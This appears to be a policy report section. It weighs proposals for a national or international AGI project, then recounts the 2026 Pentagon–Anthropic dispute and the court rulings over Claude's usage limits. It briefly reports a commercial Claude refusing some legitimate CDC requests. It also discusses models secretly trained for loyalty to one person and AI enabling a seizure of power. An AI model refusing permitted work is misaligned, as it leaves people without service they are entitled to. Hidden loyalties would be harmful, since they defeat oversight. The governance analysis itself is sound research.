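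| Adjustment for chips working at 40% of capacity, but twice as fast because they use less precise arithmetic | 0.8 |
| Size of the training run | About 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's chip sales to American companies. If the project gathered most of those chips, it would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their final estimate was that the project could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote.

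Berg and Ho then checked whether the country could power all the chips in one place. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. They concluded that chips would run short before power did.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* suggests that a training run of the same size would probably be possible by 2030 without a national project, so centralisation would have saved two or three years. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending from mid-2025, so a project that started now would finish later and save less time. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers need time for smaller experiments before they can use so much compute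 well.

Private companies have been catching up in the meantime. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's largest site to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. With the lower-precision arithmetic that Berg and Ho assume, this comes to about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, roughly a sixth of the training run they estimate for a national project. OpenAI's commitments of $1.4 trillion over eight years average $175 billion a year, more than the United States would spend today if it devoted the same share of its economy as it did at the Manhattan Project's peak. A government would now contribute more by pooling all developers' chips in one project than by adding money.

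### Racing at home and racing with China

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, examines whether a single project would be wise by comparing it with several.

A merger would end the races between American companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit is smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also leads companies to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and they may win customers by selling safer products.

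A single project's effect on the race with China depends on the American lead. If the United States is 24 months from a dangerous level of AI and China is 30 months away, the United States can pause for up to six months and still get there first. If pooling compute saves it six months and China does not react, it can pause for up to twelve. A country that speeds up early can therefore slow down later without losing its lead, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety research is especially valuable.

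China might well react, though. If Beijing merged its own laboratories and saved eight months, China would be 22 months away and the United States 18. The American lead would be four months, shorter than before the merger, and both countries would reach the dangerous stage sooner. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and Beijing might try to hold it back by blockading Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips.

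A longer lead helps only if the leader is willing to use it to pause. Hadshar and Davidson point out that politicians who had merged the laboratories to beat China would find it harder to justify a pause. Private companies also dislike pausing, but they would not have asked Congress for billions of dollars by promising to win a race between nations.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that they could be wrong about China's response if China lacked the compute to compete. This caveat has some weight because China is short of chips and could not easily match the compute of a merged American project. It could still concentrate its chips in one or two laboratories, which it has not done so far, or steal the American project's results.

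### Model weights and political power

A single project could be easier or harder to protect against theft than several separate ones. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and help from the intelligence agencies. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and laboratory executives, also warns that such a project would be hard to secure.

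Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to improve security more against criminals and small states than against China. Better defences would stop many weaker attackers, but China has the resources to keep trying, and a merger would give it more reason to. The government could also protect several companies without merging them, or require them to meet a high security standard at their own expense.

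Critics of a single project worry mainly that it would concentrate power. With several developers, outsiders who understand frontier models can expose a rival's misconduct, and competition gives each company a reason to sell its best systems. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. If somebody secretly trained its models to be loyal to one person, fewer independent experts could detect this. The project would also work closely with the president, so the country would lose an independent centre of power as well as a competitive market.

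Aschenbrenner fears the opposite, that a private chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He trusts the courts, Congress and the armed forces more than any company's board. He argues that the American military could already seize power, but that institutions that have lasted for centuries prevent it. He also rejects dividing superintelligence among several companies as a way to control it, since nobody controls nuclear weapons that way.

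But part of that protection comes from people who can refuse orders. Aschenbrenner mentions generals who would not obey an illegal command. In a footnote about companies, he says that a coup would not need the cooperation of a laboratory's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a government project. If AI systems did most of the work of the project and later of the army, a president would need far fewer willing people, and the record of the old institutions would be a less reliable guide to the new situation.

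A well-designed project could reduce the danger. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could forbid the project from investing in media companies or political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules. Unlike separate companies, which have to sell to the public to survive, a single project would sell to the public only as long as the policy lasted.

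Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralisation is probably harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and somebody with a higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing. Their case also relies on the government regulating competing companies reasonably well. Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional commitment to pause suggests that voluntary promises are a poor substitute for regulation. Even so, a government's failure to regulate several companies is a weak reason to trust it with a single project, and Hadshar and Davidson expect good versions of both arrangements to be possible in the same circumstances.

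They also reject the claim that a merger will happen anyway. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both make money. A government that wants control can get it through contracts and partnerships. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, adds that general models are of limited military use without secret information about how to apply them. The armed forces know how to protect that information and can do so without enlisting a whole industry.

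Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, would rather not commit the country to either course yet. As Clark (2026) describes their strategy in *Import AI 473*, the United States should pay now for safety research, better information about foreign AI, and ways to verify agreements, so that it can choose later. This is sensible if there will be time to choose. Aschenbrenner would reply that a project set up during a crisis would be chaotic, and that the model weights would already have been stolen.

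### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational enough to understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might go to war before the project could finish. Racing also increases the danger of losing control of the AI, and a government that won would hold enough power to endanger its own democracy.

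Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a trust dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma of OpenAI's "countries plan", each state did better by paying whatever the other did. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. With invented payoffs, suppose that each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. When the chance that the rival will hold back is *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better if

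3p > p + 1

which means that *p* must be above one half. A government would have to think its rival more likely than not to keep an agreement. Inspections and other ways of checking compliance could raise *p*, and announcing a Manhattan Project would lower it.

The objection is powerful, but it depends on what a government expects its rival to do. Even with these payoffs, a government that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too. Supporters of a national project can also argue that superintelligence would be very useful rather than decisive, but that weakens both the prediction of war and the case for an emergency merger. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that predictions like his can help bring about the dangerous world they describe by persuading officials to treat AI as a matter of national survival.

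In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe more concretely what a rival might do. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state bidding for sole control of superintelligence should expect sabotage, from cyberattacks that spoil its training runs to missile strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", comparing it to the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attack.

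A single project would be especially exposed to attack. Nobody could hide a data centre that used more electricity than New York City, and one successful attack could stop the whole national effort. Beijing could also interpret the project more easily than the activities of several companies, since its purpose would be on record in an act of Congress. A government could spread the project over many sites, but it would lose some of the security advantages of a single site.

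Private laboratories would also risk sabotage if they came close enough to superintelligence. The threat of sabotage deters only if each country can tell how far the other has progressed and knows what would provoke an attack. Judging progress in AI is harder than counting missiles, because much of it comes from better methods, which satellites cannot detect. A mistaken strike could start a war, which the threat was meant to prevent.

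### Secrecy and the nuclear comparison

Most of Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the original Manhattan Project. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued against repeating that secrecy. If a project hides its systems' capabilities, he reasoned, only its few alignment researchers can look for faults, and they are under pressure from their employers. Secrecy also lets a handful of leaders choose the AI's goals before anyone else knows about the choice.

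Kokotajlo has since helped write AI Futures' *AI 2040*, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and countries deliberately leave their compute vulnerable to destruction by others. This plan is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's project, though he and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI and expected AI to improve very quickly.

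Publishing everything would also help the least careful developers, and in the 2013 race model, competitors that know more about each other generally take more risks. A project can instead guard its weights and its most useful training methods while publishing test results, serious incidents and the goals it trains its models to pursue. Kokotajlo's objection to secrecy applies mainly to hiding these results, incidents and goals, which would be of little use to a thief. Aschenbrenner also accepts that keeping Congress ignorant was a mistake, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials.

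Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to how nuclear analogies are shaping AI policy. These analogies have become common in government. In February 2025, for example, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department now runs the Genesis Mission, which has not merged any developers. Gibbons still thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about individuals with too much power. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions.

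A nuclear weapon kills people directly, while a released AI model does damage through the many users who misuse it, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of a public release. A merger would take the release decision away from several chief executives but could leave it with one president. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to launch nuclear weapons first, so the nuclear example supports shared control at least as much as it supports a national project.

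The Manhattan Project also had a clear end. Its scientists knew they were building a bomb and could test one in the desert. A national AI project would have to decide after each training run whether the new system was safe enough to help build the next, and a successful test would not settle the question. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had no customers, it would also take over an industry with hundreds of millions of them.

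### Safety features for a government project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and proposes seven features to make a centralised government AI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should create one.

| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever compute rises by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability |
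| Pauses | Staff or leaders can order an emergency stop, and the project must argue that each new stage is safe before starting it |
| An expert board | Technical experts approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems, with legal authority from Congress |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A team separate from the people managing the risks estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint |
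| A geopolitics division | Specialists follow foreign programmes and plan for theft, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power |
| A verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement, perhaps with controls built into AI chips |
| A plan for automated research | The board limits what AI systems may do in research, and people supervise them more closely as they speed it up |

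Hastings-Woodhouse bases her proposed reporting system on CRITIC, a network that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her system would alert leaders when an AI model suddenly shows a dangerous ability. She would set the reporting thresholds well below the level that triggers a pause, so that leaders have time to react.

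Researchers who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel, and someone else would argue their case to keep them anonymous. The project would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it. The channel would matter more than it would in a company, where unhappy researchers can resign and join a competitor.

She also wants the project to keep checking whether alignment will be solved in time, and to stay willing to abandon the race if it won't. The expert board is the most important feature for this purpose because it could refuse to permit a training run the president wanted. Its power would depend on Congress passing a law and the president obeying it. Such a board would be better than a safety committee without legal authority, but it doesn't fully answer Hadshar and Davidson's question about who could enforce the rules against a project that had become extremely powerful.

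### Who could stop a dangerous step

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, suggests a less drastic arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Companies would keep developing AGI, but people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Stronger corporate governance and the host country's laws would restrain the companies, and the plan needs no new treaty. Foreigners would share in the profits and have less reason to fear losing the race, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race model.

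However, a share of the profits gives a foreign government little power to stop a training run, whereas the company's directors and the host government could stop one. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a second Forethought note, raises the further problem that if a company came close to overwhelming power, its own government would probably take control. The result would be a national project set up in haste and without foreign partners. Foreign shareholders might receive compensation, but they would lose whatever influence they had.

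William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes giving other countries more direct control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and its members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which countries founded in the 1960s to own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes.

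The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing the goals it is trained to pursue, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block a deployment. However, the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes only the first requirement. Without the second, the eight smaller founders, with 15% of the votes between them, could not block anything by themselves.

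MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include starting a new training run. A general policy on when to scale up would need two thirds of the votes, but the United States could decide alone on individual runs within that policy. This is a serious gap for anyone who thinks training itself may be dangerous.

MacAskill adds physical checks in case the United States breaks the agreement. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The project would also encrypt the weights so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a curve and gives each founder one point on it. If six points are needed to determine the curve, any six founders can recover the key, but five learn nothing about it because their points fit every possible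 key equally well.

This protects weights in storage better than weights in use, because a model normally has to be decrypted to run. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy the weights. MacAskill concedes that the US government may not accept the kill switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy those.

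| Arrangement | Who could stop a dangerous step | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate American companies | Each company for its own models, and the government through regulation | Competitors carry on, and regulation comes too late |
| A single American project | The president and the project's leaders, or Congress by withholding money | Leaders want to beat China, and Congress may not know enough |
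| A single project with Hastings-Woodhouse's board | The board as well | The president ignores or replaces it |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Company directors and the host government | The host government takes over |
| MacAskill's international project | The United States, any four founders in major decisions, and holders of the kill switches | The United States starts training on its own authority or seizes the data centres |

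More people could block decisions in MacAskill's project than in the other proposals, which is valuable if the main danger is reckless haste or an American autocracy. The project could also be slow, and a competitor outside it might catch up. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself gradually and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, the case for any single project is weaker.

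### What a merger would do to a safety-focused company

These plans would affect a company such as Anthropic in very different ways. As one of the commission's contractors, it could probably keep its products and other customers. In Aschenbrenner's project, its most advanced models would become part of a defence programme. Hadshar and Davidson mention a narrower option in which a central project trains and tests the basic models, then shares them with companies that adapt and sell them. The company would keep its income, but it could no longer choose how to train a frontier model from the start, and some safety methods have to begin at that stage.

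The company's researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and, in Aschenbrenner's words, "reduced freedom to leave". Foreign researchers might not get security clearance, which the United States normally gives only to its own citizens. In 2017 OpenAI's executives dropped their plan to sell to rival governments after employees talked about quitting. Quitting would be harder for staff of a single national project, because they would have no other frontier laboratory to go to and the government could make it difficult to leave. MacAskill expects some of the best researchers to avoid a purely American project for reasons like these.

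Safety research would probably also become less public. Companies publish it partly to attract staff and customers and to look more responsible than their competitors, and a project without competitors would lack those reasons. Officials might also classify results that reveal how the models work. Academics and groups such as LawZero and METR would then know less about the systems that most needed checking. But safety researchers inside the project could apply their methods to all of the country's frontier models, rather than only their own company's.

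How much a company gained from a single project would depend on whether it could still refuse work. A private developer can turn down a contract, restrict how its models are used or delay a model, even if it loses money. Under the Defense Production Act the government might compel it to accept the work, and in a full merger the government would overrule its managers. By removing Anthropic's domestic rivals, a merger could create the situation in which the company has promised to delay a highly capable model, but the government would then decide whether to delay it.

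## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal label that shuts a supplier out of defence work as a security danger. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could have ended the contract and bought from another company instead. Anthropic's rivals were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, so the dispute shows what a safety-focused developer can achieve, and lose, by refusing a state customer alone.

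### Two limits in a defence contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. From March 2025, military users could use Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

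Anthropic relaxed its ordinary usage policy for the Pentagon. It allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, among other things. It kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two restrictions. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons alone, an objection that could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, an objection that better models would strengthen.

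Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to observe both restrictions because it had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what military users asked Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring system could not block requests.

### The February deadline

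In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new use of Claude, on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December, Dario Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

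On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials to include "any lawful use" language. Amodei argued publicly for limits the same month in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and newspapers began reporting on the negotiations.

Mistrust grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes press reports that the contractor was Palantir. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

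Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

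Amodei answered on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The company had just made its promise to pause development conditional on what its competitors did. But it kept these restrictions even though Hegseth had told it that other suppliers would accept his terms.

### The ban and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which would have covered work unrelated to defence.

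Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. Hegseth issued the formal designation on March 3, based on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before, after both public announcements. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the unfinished contract.

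OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. But the company also agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes, and the limits OpenAI described largely followed existing law and Pentagon policy.

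Even if that is the only difference, it matters, because Anthropic wanted its restrictions to hold even where the law allowed the use, while a limit that follows the law changes whenever officials change the rules or reinterpret them. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, but a limit tied to current law does give less protection than one that applies regardless of the law. OpenAI's approach had the advantage of keeping a developer with some stated limits inside the Pentagon's systems.

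### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It filed both cases on March 9. The first law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and command. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law before Lin in San Francisco, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company contesting an exclusion under it must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

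Neither designation bars civilian agencies from using Claude or stops defence contractors from using it in unrelated work. Those wider bans came only from the social media posts. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his order to contractors, but he did not withdraw it.

Anthropic won its first ruling on March 26, when Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a measure while a case continues. She blocked the designation under the 2010 law and both wider bans. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by ordinary means.

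On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. That left one designation suspended and the other in force, so both sides could say they were winning.

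In her final ruling on August 27, Lin cancelled the designation under the 2010 law and made the injunction permanent, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. In early September, Michael wrote on X that the Pentagon still considered the company a supply chain risk, as reported in the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was legally right, because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law.

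The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, were in the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. The table compares their decision with Lin's.

| Question | Lin, on the 2010 law | D.C. Circuit majority, on the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | An adversary that might secretly sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails the military, whatever the motive |
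| Why did the Pentagon act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a chance to respond first? | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, because the need to move quickly justified hearing from it afterwards |
| Did milder measures need more attention? | Yes, because the Pentagon showed no sign of having considered any | No, because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain |

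The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, which it considered narrower. A government that loses under one law may therefore get much the same result under the other. The courts disagree directly about why the Pentagon acted, since this affects the constitutional right to free speech under either law.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

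The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, and WIRED expected appeals in both cases to last for years.

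### Punishment, pressure or a real danger

Lin relied heavily on the government's words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for about two years, during which the government cleared it for secret work and praised its product. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in records from before the dispute became public.

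Evidence also supported the D.C. Circuit majority. Amodei had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing his contracts. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24 as the penalty for not signing, two days before Amodei publicly refused. These facts make the contract term look like the main cause, although by then Amodei had already published his essay and given a newspaper interview about the same limits.

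The ultimatum is much harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. A company that wanted to poison its models could sign the contract and do it anyway. The government's lawyers argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Yet Hegseth had offered to keep buying from Anthropic if it signed, and besides the designation, he had threatened to force it to supply the military. He probably threatened the designation to get the contract term he wanted, and carried out the threat when Anthropic publicly refused. This is closer to the majority's account of his motive than to Lin's, but it gives little support to the claim that Anthropic was dangerous.

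The Pentagon's account of the danger also changed. In March Michael claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risks of future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the true concern.

The appeals court majority thought Anthropic's updates to Claude were enough to uphold the blacklisting, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

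A similar problem had occurred on a small scale in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix it. Nobody suggested that the refusals were malicious, but the reason may not matter to a soldier whose software will not respond.

Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it. A government lawyer replied at a July hearing that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware. He was probably right that tests can miss rare failures, but the same is true of tests on the models that replaced Claude. The government conceded this when it accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

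The majority's reasoning could also apply well beyond usage restrictions. The majority held that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Every careful developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If a secretary can treat that training as manipulation, ordinary safety work might justify excluding a company. Henderson preferred to read "manipulate" more narrowly, as covering deliberate deception, like the other verbs in the law, and not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract. Frazier (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

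### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that the armed forces answer to an elected president and Congress, and that if a company can forbid something the law allows, its unelected executives gain a say over national defence. Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. The Pentagon's case is also practical, since an officer in the middle of an operation cannot stop to ask whether a search counts as mass surveillance under a vendor's policy. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

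Uniform terms also have practical advantages. The military buys AI from several developers, often through contractors that build it into larger systems. If each developer set its own rules, a commander would have to know which model each tool used. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that stays in a critical role while keeping control over lawful uses, because the military then cannot be sure what it has bought.

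Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. By his account, the two sides agreed about these uses and disagreed only about who should decide on them. If so, the restrictions would have barely limited the military, and the Pentagon would have had little reason to care so much about removing them unless it wanted to keep its options open or avoid setting a precedent.

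Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Anthropic did not claim a right to the contract. He argued that a manufacturer knows where its product fails and should be able to say so in the terms of sale. A supplier that considers a use dangerous or wrong can decline to take part, and the customer can go elsewhere. If the government then tries to ruin the supplier, other companies learn to keep quiet about the dangers of their products, including dangers that officials need to know about.

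Both arguments are persuasive, and they overlap less than the rhetoric suggested. The democratic argument gives the Pentagon good reason to choose another supplier. Lin said it was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help. But the argument does not justify ordering private companies to stop all business with Anthropic. A designation limited to military systems is harder to judge. Claude can reach the Pentagon inside other companies' products, and the D.C. Circuit majority thought a clean break was a reasonable way to remove it. But Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules also allow the Pentagon to exclude subcontractors.

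Democracy also involves Congress, not just the defense secretary. Congress writes the surveillance laws and has set conditions on when the Pentagon may call a supplier a security risk. If a form of AI surveillance is legal only because Congress has never considered it, a clause allowing all lawful uses leaves the decision to the executive branch. Anthropic is right about this gap, but a contract is a poor way to close it. A company's restrictions apply only to its own products, and the company can drop them later under pressure, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A law would bind every supplier and have the democratic authority that Anthropic's policy lacks.

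### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic offered to give it up. Anthropic told the court that if the designation and the wider bans all stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients linked to the Pentagon, and its total revenue in 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". On that estimate, these measures could cost the company at least 20 times as much in one year as losing the agreement.

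Anthropic had documented much smaller losses by the time of Lin's ruling. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. Reuters later reported, without giving a breakdown, the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions.

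It is unclear how much the Pentagon itself stopped paying. Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and used this to argue that the company had suffered little harm.

They also pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and to a rise in its valuation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. The growth shows that Anthropic could survive the dispute with that protection, and by September it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A smaller developer, or one that depended on defence work, might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms before a court could intervene.

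The September ruling may increase the cost. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised defence contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation does not require this, but a contractor that uses Claude for other work must keep it out of all its military work, and may find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether.

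Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's models. In April the company gave federal agencies access to its Mythos model, and Amodei discussed cooperation with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) started using the model. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so part of the Pentagon was apparently adopting a product from a company the Pentagon had declared too dangerous to use. Anthropic also participates in the Genesis Mission, although the government restricted access to the company's Fable 5 model in June.

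Mythos gave Anthropic some protection, because officials could not easily get the same abilities elsewhere. This supports the argument that a safety-focused developer needs to be at the frontier to have influence. Uncomfortably, though, a developer that relies on being indispensable has to keep building more powerful models than its rivals.

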